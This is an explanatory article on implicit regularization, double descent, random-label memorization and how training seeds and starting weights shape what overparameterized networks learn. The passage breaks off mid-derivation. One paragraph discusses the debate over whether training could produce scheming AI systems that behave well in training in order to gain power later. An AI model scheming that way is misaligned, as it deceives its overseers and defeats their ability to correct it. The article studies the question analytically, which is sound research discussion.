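# Implicit regularization, double descent and benign overfitting: does added capacity fix what a neural network learns?

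## Why fitting the training data leaves other behavior open

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, and the parameters determine which output each input produces. A network often has far more parameters than there are training examples. If it has more than it needs to fit those examples exactly, it is overparameterized, and a great many settings of its parameters fit equally well. Training still tends to find a setting that also works on new examples, and larger networks often do better than smaller ones.

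Fitting the training data leaves a network's other behavior open, and three bodies of research deal with this fact. Work on implicit regularization studies which of the many fitting solutions training arrives at. Work on double descent studies how error on new examples changes as a model grows, and work on benign overfitting studies how a model can fit even the mistakes in its training data without much harm to its predictions on new examples. All three bear on whether extra capacity, meaning a wider range of functions that the model can represent, determines what a network learns or leaves more outcomes possible.

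### Training, testing and a small example

Suppose engineers want a neural network to sort photographs into ten kinds of object. They collect photographs, label each one correctly, and give the network's parameters random starting values. They then define a training loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the labels and near zero when they match. Gradient descent reduces the loss step by step. At each step, a computer calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples each time, which takes less computation but makes the path noisier.

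Training depends partly on chance, because a random number generator sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples. The number that starts the generator is called the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied both the starting parameters and the order of the examples across fifty training runs of language models. Runs that differ only in their seed end at different parameters, even though everything their designers chose is the same.

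Engineers check whether training has worked by measuring test error, the share of mistakes on examples held back from training but drawn from the same source. A model generalizes if its test error is low, and it interpolates the data if it fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels.

A polynomial shows how little an exact fit settles. Let the training data be the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and let the model be a cubic, which has four coefficients. The straight line y = x passes through all three points. So does every curve of the form

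f(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2),

because the added term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2 whatever the value of c. Between the points the choice of c matters a little: at x = 1.5 the curve with c = 1 gives 1.125 and the curve with c = −1 gives 1.875. At x = 3 the same two curves give 9 and −3, and at x = 10 they give 730 and −710. The training loss is zero for both.

The data contain no information about c, so the fitting method determines its value. An inductive bias is anything that makes a method favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. The bias can be explicit, such as a penalty added to the objective. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a high-degree polynomial whose coefficients are penalized more heavily for higher powers of x. In the example above, a steep penalty of this kind pushes c toward zero and the curve toward the line. Implicit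 regularization is an inductive bias that comes from the training procedure, with no penalty in the objective.

A polynomial of higher degree would have more free numbers like c, so a wider range of curves would fit the training data. The fitting method determines which of those curves is learned, and a method that always returned the same curve for the same data would leave nothing open, however high the degree.

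Neural networks are in a similar position, with many more free directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes a possibly high-dimensional set of parameter settings with zero training error, where the setting that training reaches can depend on the starting point, the step size and the noise. However, different settings can compute the same function. In common kinds of network, for example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. A large set of fitting parameters therefore does not by itself imply a large variety of behavior, and experiments are needed to show that variety.

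### What classical statistics led people to expect

Statisticians had long treated spare flexibility as a danger. Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size and fitting the same type of model to each one. Bias is the gap between the average of these fits and the truth. Variance is how widely the individual fits scatter around their average. For squared error the two add up in a simple way:

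expected test error = bias² + variance + noise in the labels.

A straight line fitted to data from a curve has high bias and low variance, since it misses the curve in much the same way from sample to sample. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points has little bias but high variance, because it fits the noise in each sample. As the model class gets richer, test error should follow a U-shaped curve, falling while bias shrinks and then rising as variance takes over. Models smaller than the best size, at the bottom of the U, underfit, and larger ones overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook as saying that a model with zero training error is overfit and will typically generalize poorly.

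That sentence was a rule of thumb, not a theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical results guarantee good generalization when the model class is simple enough. The results give no such guarantee for a rich class, but they don't prove that it must generalize badly.

An early sign that networks break the rule came from Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and varied the number of units in that layer. They added no penalty on complexity and ran the training until it had converged. On MNIST, 32 units were enough to bring the training error to zero. Past that size a larger network could not fit the training data any better,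 and the classical account predicts a rising test error. Test error kept falling. In a further test on small subsets of the data, the researchers assigned random labels to 5 percent of the examples to provoke overfitting, and again larger networks did better. (On many problems test error first climbs to a peak around the size at which an exact fit becomes possible, and the improvement comes after it: this is double descent.)

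Neyshabur and colleagues inferred that something other than network size was limiting complexity, perhaps a tendency of the optimization toward solutions with small weights. They also asserted that the vast majority of parameter settings that fit the data perfectly would overfit severely. This was a conjecture, since they did not count or sample those settings. It remained to be shown that such networks can represent bad solutions and that training can reach them.

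### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks after replacing the label of every training image with a random one. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so a network could fit the training data only by memorizing each image's label. They did not change the network, its size or the optimizer settings.

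On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 percent training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.8 percent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2 percent of the random labels without being tuned to fit them.

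| Small Inception network on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, with regularizers | 100% | 89.1% |
| True labels, without regularizers | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random labels, without regularizers | 100% | 9.8% |

The regularizers here were weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and random cropping of the images. They help by about three percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between 86 percent and 10 percent.

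Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the success of training on random labels rules out one explanation of why overparameterized networks generalize, namely that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent. If every reachable function were simple, that training would have failed. Because the same architecture and optimizer can both memorize random labels and generalize from real ones, an explanation of generalization has to involve the data as well as the network.

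Wilson objects that none of this is unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly while generalizing reasonably well, and a 150th-degree polynomial with the rising penalty can fit pure noise and still give a sensible curve on structured data. He argues that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions is enough to produce these results, and that theories allowing for such preferences have existed for decades. His objection weakens the claim that generalization needs a new theory. But the preference still matters, and for a network trained without penalties, researchers still have to find out what it is.

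### Bad solutions to the real data

A network that has memorized random labels is a bad classifier, but it is a fit to the wrong labels. It does not show that the correct training labels also admit bad fits. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, set out to find some. They added a second term to the training loss, computed on extra examples from the same source as the training data (the "poison" set). Writing p for the probability that the network gives to the correct label, they minimized

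(1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set.

The first term rewards correct answers on the training examples, the second rewards wrong answers on the poison examples, and β sets the balance between them. A sufficiently overparameterized network can do both at once, fitting the true training labels but failing on new inputs.

Their clearest case is a toy problem, the swiss roll, in which points of two classes wind around each other in a plane. Ordinary SGD reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5 percent test accuracy. The researchers then started the poisoned training from the parameters SGD had reached at every tenth pass through the data. Close to each of these points they found parameters with near-perfect training accuracy and test accuracy below 53 percent, where guessing gives 50. They also trained a much larger network, ResNet-18,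 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN collection). Starting from the same weights, it reached 100 percent training accuracy both times, but its test accuracy was 97.1 percent after ordinary training and 28.2 percent after poisoned training, where guessing among ten digits gives 10. The researchers show the closeness in weight space only for the swiss roll, in a two-dimensional projection.

Standard training can reach solutions that fit the training data but do poorly on new data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found that a bad starting point is enough to cause this. They first trained a ResNet-18 on randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images, then continued with the correct labels and plain SGD. Training accuracy again reached 100 percent, but test accuracy was 56.0 percent, compared with 84.8 percent from a random start. The network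 had moved only about a fifth as far from the bad starting point as it normally moves from a random one, just enough to fit the correct labels. When they added weight decay and random changes to the images, the gap in test accuracy nearly disappeared (94.2 against 94.7 percent). The random start, and often some explicit regularization, therefore help keep normal training away from bad solutions.

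Huang and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the loss itself. They trained one image network with thirteen different optimizers, two of which do not use gradients in the ordinary way. All thirteen resulting networks generalized far better than a linear model that also fit the training images perfectly but reached only 49 percent test accuracy. Their explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that good solutions occupy much more of the parameter space than bad ones, so almost any search would find one.

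Training can fit the data without finding the solution that generalizes best. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on all 60,000 MNIST digits, on a tenth of them and on a hundredth. All three networks fit the smallest set, and the one trained on the most data was the most accurate on new digits. Training on the smallest set alone never produced a network like it.

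### Four questions about a trained network

All these experiments measure test error, which is the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data. We can use it to judge whether a network is usually right on familiar kinds of input, but three other questions are easy to confuse with this one.

Separate training runs can reach the same test error and still disagree on individual inputs. Two models that are each wrong on a fraction e of inputs can differ on at most 2e of them, but any amount of disagreement up to that limit is possible. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained fifty copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. All had almost exactly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 75.9 percent, which allows two copies to disagree on up to 48 percent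 of the images. On average, a pair disagreed on 16 percent. For language models, the natural comparison is between the probabilities that two runs give to the next word or word fragment. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that runs of larger models drifted apart and then converged again late in training, while runs of smaller models never converged again.

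Runs can also disagree on inputs unlike the training data, that is, under distribution shift. The limit of 2e on disagreement does not apply there, because e was measured on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues tested their fifty networks on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51 percent of these pictures, compared with about 25 percent of ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The polynomial example is similar, since the curves nearly coincide at x = 1.5 but are more than a thousand apart at x = 10.

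Even when runs agree on a behavior, it may not be the one their designers wanted. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicts the label in such data, so a hundred runs could all learn to use it, agree with one another and score well on the test set, but all be unfit for patients whom no doctor has yet examined.

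The answers matter to a dispute over whether training could produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting them, which is that a very wide variety of goals would lead to scheming and so to good performance in training. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the inference. If training reliably produces one kind of behavior among the many that fit the data, the number of alternatives is little evidence of which one will result. But training would also have to do this reliably on inputs unlike the training data, and the behavior would have to be what designers intend, and low test error does not establish either condition.

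## How gradient descent picks one solution in a linear model

For a linear model, a short calculation shows which of the many exact fits gradient descent will reach. A linear model predicts

f(x) = w · x,

where x is a list of p numbers describing the input, w is a list of p weights, and the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the products. The weights are the model's only parameters. The entries of x may themselves be complicated functions of some raw measurement z. The cubic in the previous section, for instance, is a linear model whose input has the four entries 1, z, z² and z³.

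Suppose there are n training examples, fewer than the p weights, and that no training input is a weighted sum of the others. Then infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. The smallest case has one example and two weights. Take the input (2, 1) with the label 2. A pair of weights fits this example if

2w₁ + w₂ = 2,

which is the equation of a straight line. Every point on the line has zero training loss.

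### Every update is a sum of training inputs

Let the training loss be half the squared error, and write e for the error itself, the prediction minus the label. In the example, e = 2w₁ + w₂ − 2. A small increase in w₁ changes the loss at the rate 2e and a small increase in w₂ changes it at the rate e, so the gradient is e · (2, 1), the error times the training input. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts 0.1e · (2, 1) from the weights at each step. From a start at (0, 0), the weights go through

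(0, 0), (0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3), (0.7, 0.35), …

while the error halves each time, from −2 to −1 to −0.5 to −0.25. The limit is (0.8, 0.4). Every point on the way is a multiple of the training input (2, 1), because each step adds a multiple of that input and the start contributes nothing else.

The same holds with n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and errors e₁, …, eₙ. For a step size η, the update is

new w = old w − η(e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ),

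so each update is a weighted sum of training inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the inputs, and weights that start at zero never leave it. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, the search therefore takes place in at most n dimensions, however many weights the model has.

If the step size is small enough, the errors shrink to zero, so the weights settle at a point that fits the data and lies in the span of the training inputs. Only one point does both. To see why, let d be the difference between any two such points. Both points fit the data, so d · xᵢ = 0 for every training input xᵢ. Since d also lies in the span, it is a weighted sum of those inputs, so d · d = 0. Therefore d is the zero vector, and the two points are the same.

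Call this point w*. Any other exact fit has the form w* + v, where v is at right angles to every training input and hence to w*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖w* + v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖²,

where the bars denote length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every other exact fit is therefore longer than w*. Gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the shortest weight vector, although length appears nowhere in the training loss. If X is the table whose rows are the training inputs and y is the list of labels, then

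w* = X⁺y, with X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X.

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits this result to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues. SGD and momentum methods also keep the weights in the span, because SGD uses only some of the terms of the sum at each step and momentum methods add in earlier updates. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) concludes that almost all such methods reach the same minimum-norm solution. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, can leave the span and favor solutions that are small by some other measure.

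### The part of the starting point that survives training

Neural networks start from random weights, so it matters what happens when a linear model does too. Split the starting point w₀ into a part inside the span of the training inputs and a part at right angles to it. The updates change only the first part. At the end of training the weights are

X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w₀,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The matrix I − X⁺X removes from w₀ everything that lies in the span and keeps the rest. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, a set of lecture notes, states this formula for every method whose updates combine gradients, and adds that the end point is the exact fit closest to the start. The minimum-norm solution is the special case in which the start is zero.

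Suppose training in the two-weight example starts at (0, 1). The direction at right angles to the training input (2, 1) is (1, −2), and the part of (0, 1) along that direction is (−0.4, 0.8). Training therefore ends at (0.8, 0.4) + (−0.4, 0.8) = (0.4, 1.2). These weights fit the training example, since 2 × 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. On the new input (0, 1) they predict 1.2, whereas the weights from the zero start predict 0.4. On the new input (4, 2), which is a multiple of the training input, both predict 4. The training data fully determine the predictions for inputs in the span, but predictions for any other input also depend on the starting weights.

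*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes that gradient descent can reach any exact fit from a suitable starting point. For example, starting at (0.2, −0.4) leads to (1, 0). Gradient descent is therefore not inherently biased toward short weight vectors. It moves the weights no further than the data require, so the resulting vector is short when the start is at or near zero.

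An explicit penalty on length does remove the effect of the start. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) analyzes gradient descent with the penalty λ‖w‖² added to the loss. Training then reaches the same point from every start, and for small λ this point is within a distance proportional to λ of the minimum-norm solution. This happens because the penalty multiplies the part of the weights outside the span by 1 − 2ηλ at every step. But if ηλ is 0.0001, that part halves only about every 3,500 steps, so a run that stops as soon as it fits the data may still keep most of it. Weight decay is a penalty of this kind, which may be part of why it helped the network that Liu and colleagues trained from a bad start.

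### Three measures of size, three answers

So far, "shortest" has meant shortest in Euclidean length. Other reasonable measures of a weight vector's size pick out different exact fits. Two common ones are the sum of the weights' absolute values and the largest of those absolute values.

For the equation 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm must be a multiple t of (2, 1), and 2 × 2t + t = 2 gives t = 0.4, hence (0.8, 0.4). The sum of absolute values is smallest when all the weight is on the first entry, because one unit of weight there adds 2 to the prediction, while one unit on the second entry adds 1. That gives (1, 0). The largest entry is smallest when both entries are equal, and 3w = 2 gives (2/3, 2/3).

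| What the rule minimizes | Weights | Prediction on (2, 1), the training input | Prediction on (0, 1), a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value | (2/3, 2/3) | 2 | 0.67 |

Each rule gives a single answer, so all runs that follow the same rule agree. The training data do not favor any of the three rules. If the second entry of the input has no real bearing on the label, only the rule that minimizes the sum of absolute values gives the right prediction on (0, 1). If both entries matter equally, the third rule is right.

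The cubic from the previous section shows how little a determinate answer need resemble the one a person would choose. The curves through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) were

f(z) = z + c · z(z − 1)(z − 2),

and the natural choice is c = 0, the straight line. Multiplied out, the coefficients of z, z² and z³ are 1 + 2c, −3c and c, so the squared length of the coefficient vector is

(1 + 2c)² + 9c² + c² = 1 + 4c + 14c².

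This is smallest at c = −1/7, so gradient descent on the coefficients, started at zero, learns a curve that bends away from the line. At z = 1.5 the two differ by about 0.05, but at z = 10 the curve gives about −93 while the line gives 10.

Now let the four entries of the input be 1, z, z(z − 1) and z(z − 1)(z − 2). The model can represent exactly the same cubics as before. But c is now a weight of its own, so the shortest exact fit has c = 0, and the same algorithm on the same data learns the straight line. Gradient descent implicitly minimizes the length of the weight vector, and the length for a given cubic depends on how the designers wrote the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the term "implicit regularization" does not imply good generalization. How good the solution is depends on how well the built-in preference suits the problem.

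### How far two seeds disagree

The formula for the end point also gives how much two training runs disagree when they differ only in their seeds. In a linear model that reaches an exact fit, the order of the examples does not affect where training ends, so any disagreement comes from the starting weights.

Let the two runs start at w₀ and w₀′. The term X⁺y is the same for both and cancels, which leaves a difference between their predictions on a new input x of

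x · (I − X⁺X)(w₀ − w₀′).

To find its typical size, we assume that the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s²/p. We also assume that the new inputs are isotropic, meaning that their entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, so the inputs vary equally in every direction. Then s² is the mean squared output of the model before training, at every size p.

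Each entry of w₀ − w₀′ has variance 2s²/p, because the variances of two independent numbers add up. For a given input x, the expected squared difference is then 2s²/p times the squared length of the part of x that lies outside the span of the training inputs. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, derive the corresponding variance for a single run, which is half as large. The span takes up n of the p dimensions, and an isotropic input has an average squared length of one per dimension, so the part outside the span has an average squared length of p − n. Multiplying the two gives

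expected squared disagreement = 2s²(1 − n/p).

With n = 100 training examples, the numbers are as follows.

| Number of weights p | Disagreement, random start | Disagreement, start at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | s² | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.8s² | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.98s² | 0 |

Before training, two models with different seeds have an expected squared disagreement of 2s². At p = 10,000, training on a hundred examples reduces this by one percent. Both models then fit all hundred examples exactly, but on a typical new input they differ almost as much as before training. If both start at zero, they agree perfectly at every model size. The number of parameters determines how many directions the data do not constrain. The model's behavior in those directions depends on the selection rule and the starting point, which the parameter count does not determine.

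However, the growth of disagreement with p depends on the assumption that inputs are isotropic. Such inputs get longer as the model grows, since each new entry adds one to the expected squared length. If every input has length one and is equally likely to point in any direction, the disagreement is smaller by a factor of p. It then falls from 0.005s² at p = 200 to 0.0018s² at p = 1,000, because the random start contributes less to each prediction. Neal and colleagues prove a more general result under strong assumptions about how training proceeds. They show that the variance due to the start vanishes as the model grows, provided that the sensitivity of the prediction to the parameters grows more slowly than √p. In a linear model the sensitivity is the length of the input, which is about √p for isotropic inputs, so the condition just fails. Whether larger models agree more or less therefore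 depends on how the inputs and the starting weights scale with size.

The leftover part of the start also raises test error. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which no learning occurs the frozen subspace. They studied a linear "student" model that learns from the noisy outputs of a linear "teacher" with random weights. When the noise is weak, there are fewer examples than weights, and training stops at about the best moment, the expected squared error on new inputs is close to

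(s² + q²)(1 − n/p) + noise,

where q² is the mean squared size of the teacher's outputs without the noise. The s² term comes from starting weights that training never removed, and the q² term from teacher weights that the data never revealed. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes a training algorithm that shrinks the weights in the frozen directions, and its test error no longer depended on the size of the starting weights.

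A start at zero removes s² and leaves q² in place. With n = 100 and p = 1,000, all runs from zero would agree exactly, and the solution they agree on would have an error of 0.9q² even with almost no noise, nearly as large as the error of a model that always outputs zero. (This calculation is for inputs with no structure. The test error of minimum-norm solutions can be far lower when a few directions carry most of the variation in the data, and Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, trace much of the theory of double descent to exact formulas for it.)

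### Classification and the widest margin

Squared error suits problems in which the label is a quantity. For classification, engineers more often use the logistic loss or its extension to many classes, and the argument has to change. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of w · x. The logistic loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y w · x)).

The loss on a training example shrinks as y w · x grows but never reaches zero. Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such a vector leaves its classifications unchanged and brings the loss closer to zero each time, so no finite weight vector minimizes the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights therefore grow without limit. Their length doesn't affect the predicted class, so only the direction in which they grow matters for classification.

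Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this is the maximum-margin direction. A weight vector w separates the two classes with the boundary w · x = 0, and its margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest training example. Support vector machines, an older method, maximize this distance explicitly. Equivalently, the maximum-margin vector ŵ is the shortest vector w for which y w · x is at least 1 on every training example. So ŵ is also a kind of minimum-norm solution, with inequalities in place of the equations.

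This happens because, once the weights are large, each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−y w · x), which shrinks exponentially as the example gets further from the boundary. Suppose two inputs of equal length lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When the weight vector has length 10, the nearer one contributes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as much as the other. The nearest examples, called support vectors, soon account for almost all of the change in the weights, which increasingly resemble a positive combination of these examples alone. Soudry and colleagues show that such a direction satisfies exactly the conditions that define the maximum margin.

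Their theorem describes the weights after t steps as

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where for almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded. Since log t grows without limit, the first term eventually dominates from any starting point. Soudry and colleagues contrast this with squared error, where the start has a permanent effect.

But the direction converges extremely slowly. After t steps, the training loss is proportional to 1/t, while the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is proportional to 1/log t. Halving that distance requires going from t steps to t², for example from a thousand to a million, while the loss falls a thousandfold. A model can therefore have a negligible training loss and still be far from the maximum-margin direction.

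For the same reason, the influence of the starting weights fades slowly. With the logistic loss too, each update is a weighted sum of training inputs, which *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) notes is true of a broad range of losses. So the part of w₀ outside the span of the training inputs keeps its original size, and its share of the weight vector's direction shrinks only because the rest of the vector gets longer. Between a million steps and a billion, that share falls by about a third. If an input x is at right angles to every training input, w(t) · x always equals w₀ · x, so the random seed decides the class of x however long training lasts.

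Soudry and colleagues use the slow convergence to explain why training can still help after the training error has reached zero. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 400 and pass 4,000, the training error fell from 0.07 percent to zero and the error on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1 to 8.9 percent, but the loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. This combination is expected in the linear theory because, as the weights get longer, the model becomes more confident about every image, including those it still gets wrong, and the loss on the wrong ones grows. An engineer who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have stopped too early. The theorem does not cover a full network like this one, so the match is only suggestive.

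The maximum-margin result also depends on the loss function and the optimizer. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, it holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall off quickly and fails for losses with heavier tails. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam classified all the training data correctly but produced a different boundary.

Both results depend on the inputs that make up each update in a linear model staying the same throughout training. Most neural networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. When a unit outputs zero for an example, that example does not affect the unit's incoming weights, so the set of examples that shape a unit can change during training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* identifies this data-dependent selection of examples as a fundamental difference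 from linear models. Soudry and colleagues add that many solutions can tie for the maximum margin in nonlinear networks, and they expect gradient descent to have further biases that select among them.

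## Which solutions training picks in neural networks

Unlike a linear model, a neural network multiplies weights from different layers, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. As a result, two networks that compute the same function before training can fit the same data with the same algorithm and still learn different functions, only because one started with larger weights.

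### Small and large starting weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a case of this exactly. Their "diagonal" network gives each entry of the input its own hidden units and computes only linear functions. It predicts

f(x) = β · x, with βᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ²,

where the aᵢ and bᵢ are the parameters that training adjusts. All of them start at the same positive number α. Each βᵢ therefore starts at zero, and the untrained network outputs zero for every input, however large α is.

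When the prediction on a training input x is off by e, gradient descent changes aᵢ in proportion to −e · xᵢ · aᵢ. Because the change is proportional to aᵢ itself, aᵢ grows exponentially, and it grows at a higher rate where xᵢ is larger. With one training example and very small steps, the result is

βᵢ = α²(exp(s xᵢ) − exp(−s xᵢ)),

where s is the same for every entry and changes until the example fits. Take the example from the previous section, the input (2, 1) with the label 2. Training stops when 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, and solving for s gives the following weights.

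| Starting value α | Learned weights (β₁, β₂) | Prediction on the new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | (0.87, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.01) | 0.01 |

When the parameters start large, training leads to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, as in the plain linear model. When they start small, they have to grow many times over, so the difference in growth rates puts nearly all the weight on the first entry. As the starting values shrink toward zero, the solution approaches (1, 0), the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values.

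Woodworth and colleagues prove this for any number of examples. If training reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimizes the sum over all entries of α² q(βᵢ/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

For small z this function is close to z²/4, which gives the Euclidean preference. For large z it grows like |z| log |z|, which is nearly proportional to |z| once α is tiny and gives the preference for sparse solutions, which have few nonzero weights. The difference matters when only r of the d input entries affect the label. Training from a very small initialization then needs on the order of r log d examples to generalize well, while training from a large one needs on the order of d, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

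The sparse limit can be hard to reach. With a training input of (1, 0.9) and a label of 1, the two growth rates are nearly equal, and the parameters must start at about 10⁻¹⁰ for the second weight to end at 0.01. Starting this small also slows training, because the gradient shrinks to zero as the parameters do. A deeper network, which uses third or higher powers of its parameters instead of squares, has the same limits, but Woodworth and colleagues show that it can get close to the sparse one from a far less extreme start.

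The analysis also covers starting parameters that differ from one another, as in a randomly initialized network. Their relative sizes affect the solution in the large-start limit but not in the small-start limit. For this network, runs with different seeds therefore reach the same solution if the starting weights are small enough and only one exact fit has the smallest sum of absolute values.

### Lazy and rich training

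With α = 10, raising aᵢ by 0.02 and lowering bᵢ by 0.02 changes βᵢ by 0.8, so a change of 0.2 percent in each parameter is enough to fit the example. With α = 0.01, a₁ has to grow about a hundredfold. Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In the lazy regime, the network behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation at the start,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (w − w₀),

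where f₀ is the untrained network, w₀ its weights and g(x) the gradient of its output with respect to those weights. This approximation is a linear model with g(x) in place of the input, so training again ends at the exact fit closest to the start. The features g(x) stay as the random start made them, and in the rich regime they change to suit the data.

Early work found lazy training in extremely wide networks, which suggested that width was the cause. Woodworth and colleagues show that the effect of width depends on the scale of the starting weights. In a network that multiplies two weight matrices, with k hidden units and random starting weights of variance α², the product α²k determines whether training is lazy. They tested this by giving the network 60 entries of a 10-by-10 table and having it predict the other 40. When α²k was well above 1, the predictions for the missing entries stayed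 at their random starting values, but when it was well below 1, the network filled in the table with nearly the simplest solution, in a sense defined in the next part.

Widening this network with α fixed therefore moves it toward the lazy regime, and shrinking α² faster than 1/k moves it toward the rich one. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the same choice for networks with one hidden layer. If designers divide the output by the square root of the width, very wide networks train lazily. If they divide by the width itself and adjust the step size to match, the features keep changing at any width. How added capacity changes the learned function thus depends on the scaling rule designers choose.

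In nonlinear networks, the effect appears in test error. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on the MNIST digits, multiplying the usual starting weights by different factors. Every network reached 100 percent training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4 percent for factors up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for factors of 50 and above, close to the 2.7 percent of a network whose hidden layer they did not train. The usual starting scale lay just outside the lazy regime. They also fit very wide networks to a few points in a plane. Small starting weights produced straight lines from each point to the next, while large ones produced smooth curves whose shape depended on the relative scale of the two layers.

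### Directions that grow one after another

Matrix completion is a richer test than fitting a single list of weights. The task is to predict the missing entries of a table from the known ones, such as the ratings that viewers gave to films. Without assumptions about the table, the missing entries could be anything, but they become predictable if the table has low rank. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row, and a table of rank r is a sum of r such tables. Any table can be split into rank-one pieces at right angles to each other, and the sizes of these pieces are its singular values.

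Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, wrote an unknown table as a product of two matrices, large enough for the product to have any rank, and trained the matrices by gradient descent. In one experiment, the table was a symmetric 50-by-50 table of rank 2, and the training data were 300 random weighted sums of its 1,275 free entries. With small initial values and small steps, gradient descent on the two matrices reconstructed the table well. Gradient descent directly on the table's entries also fit the data but reconstructed the table poorly.

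"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectures that when a matrix is trained as a product of factors, training finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This would be the matrix version of the preference for sparse solutions, with singular values in place of weights. The proof covers only measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result, so it does not apply to matrix completion.

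Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, looked at the path of training instead of its end point. For a product of N matrices that start small and balanced in size, they derived how fast each singular value σ grows:

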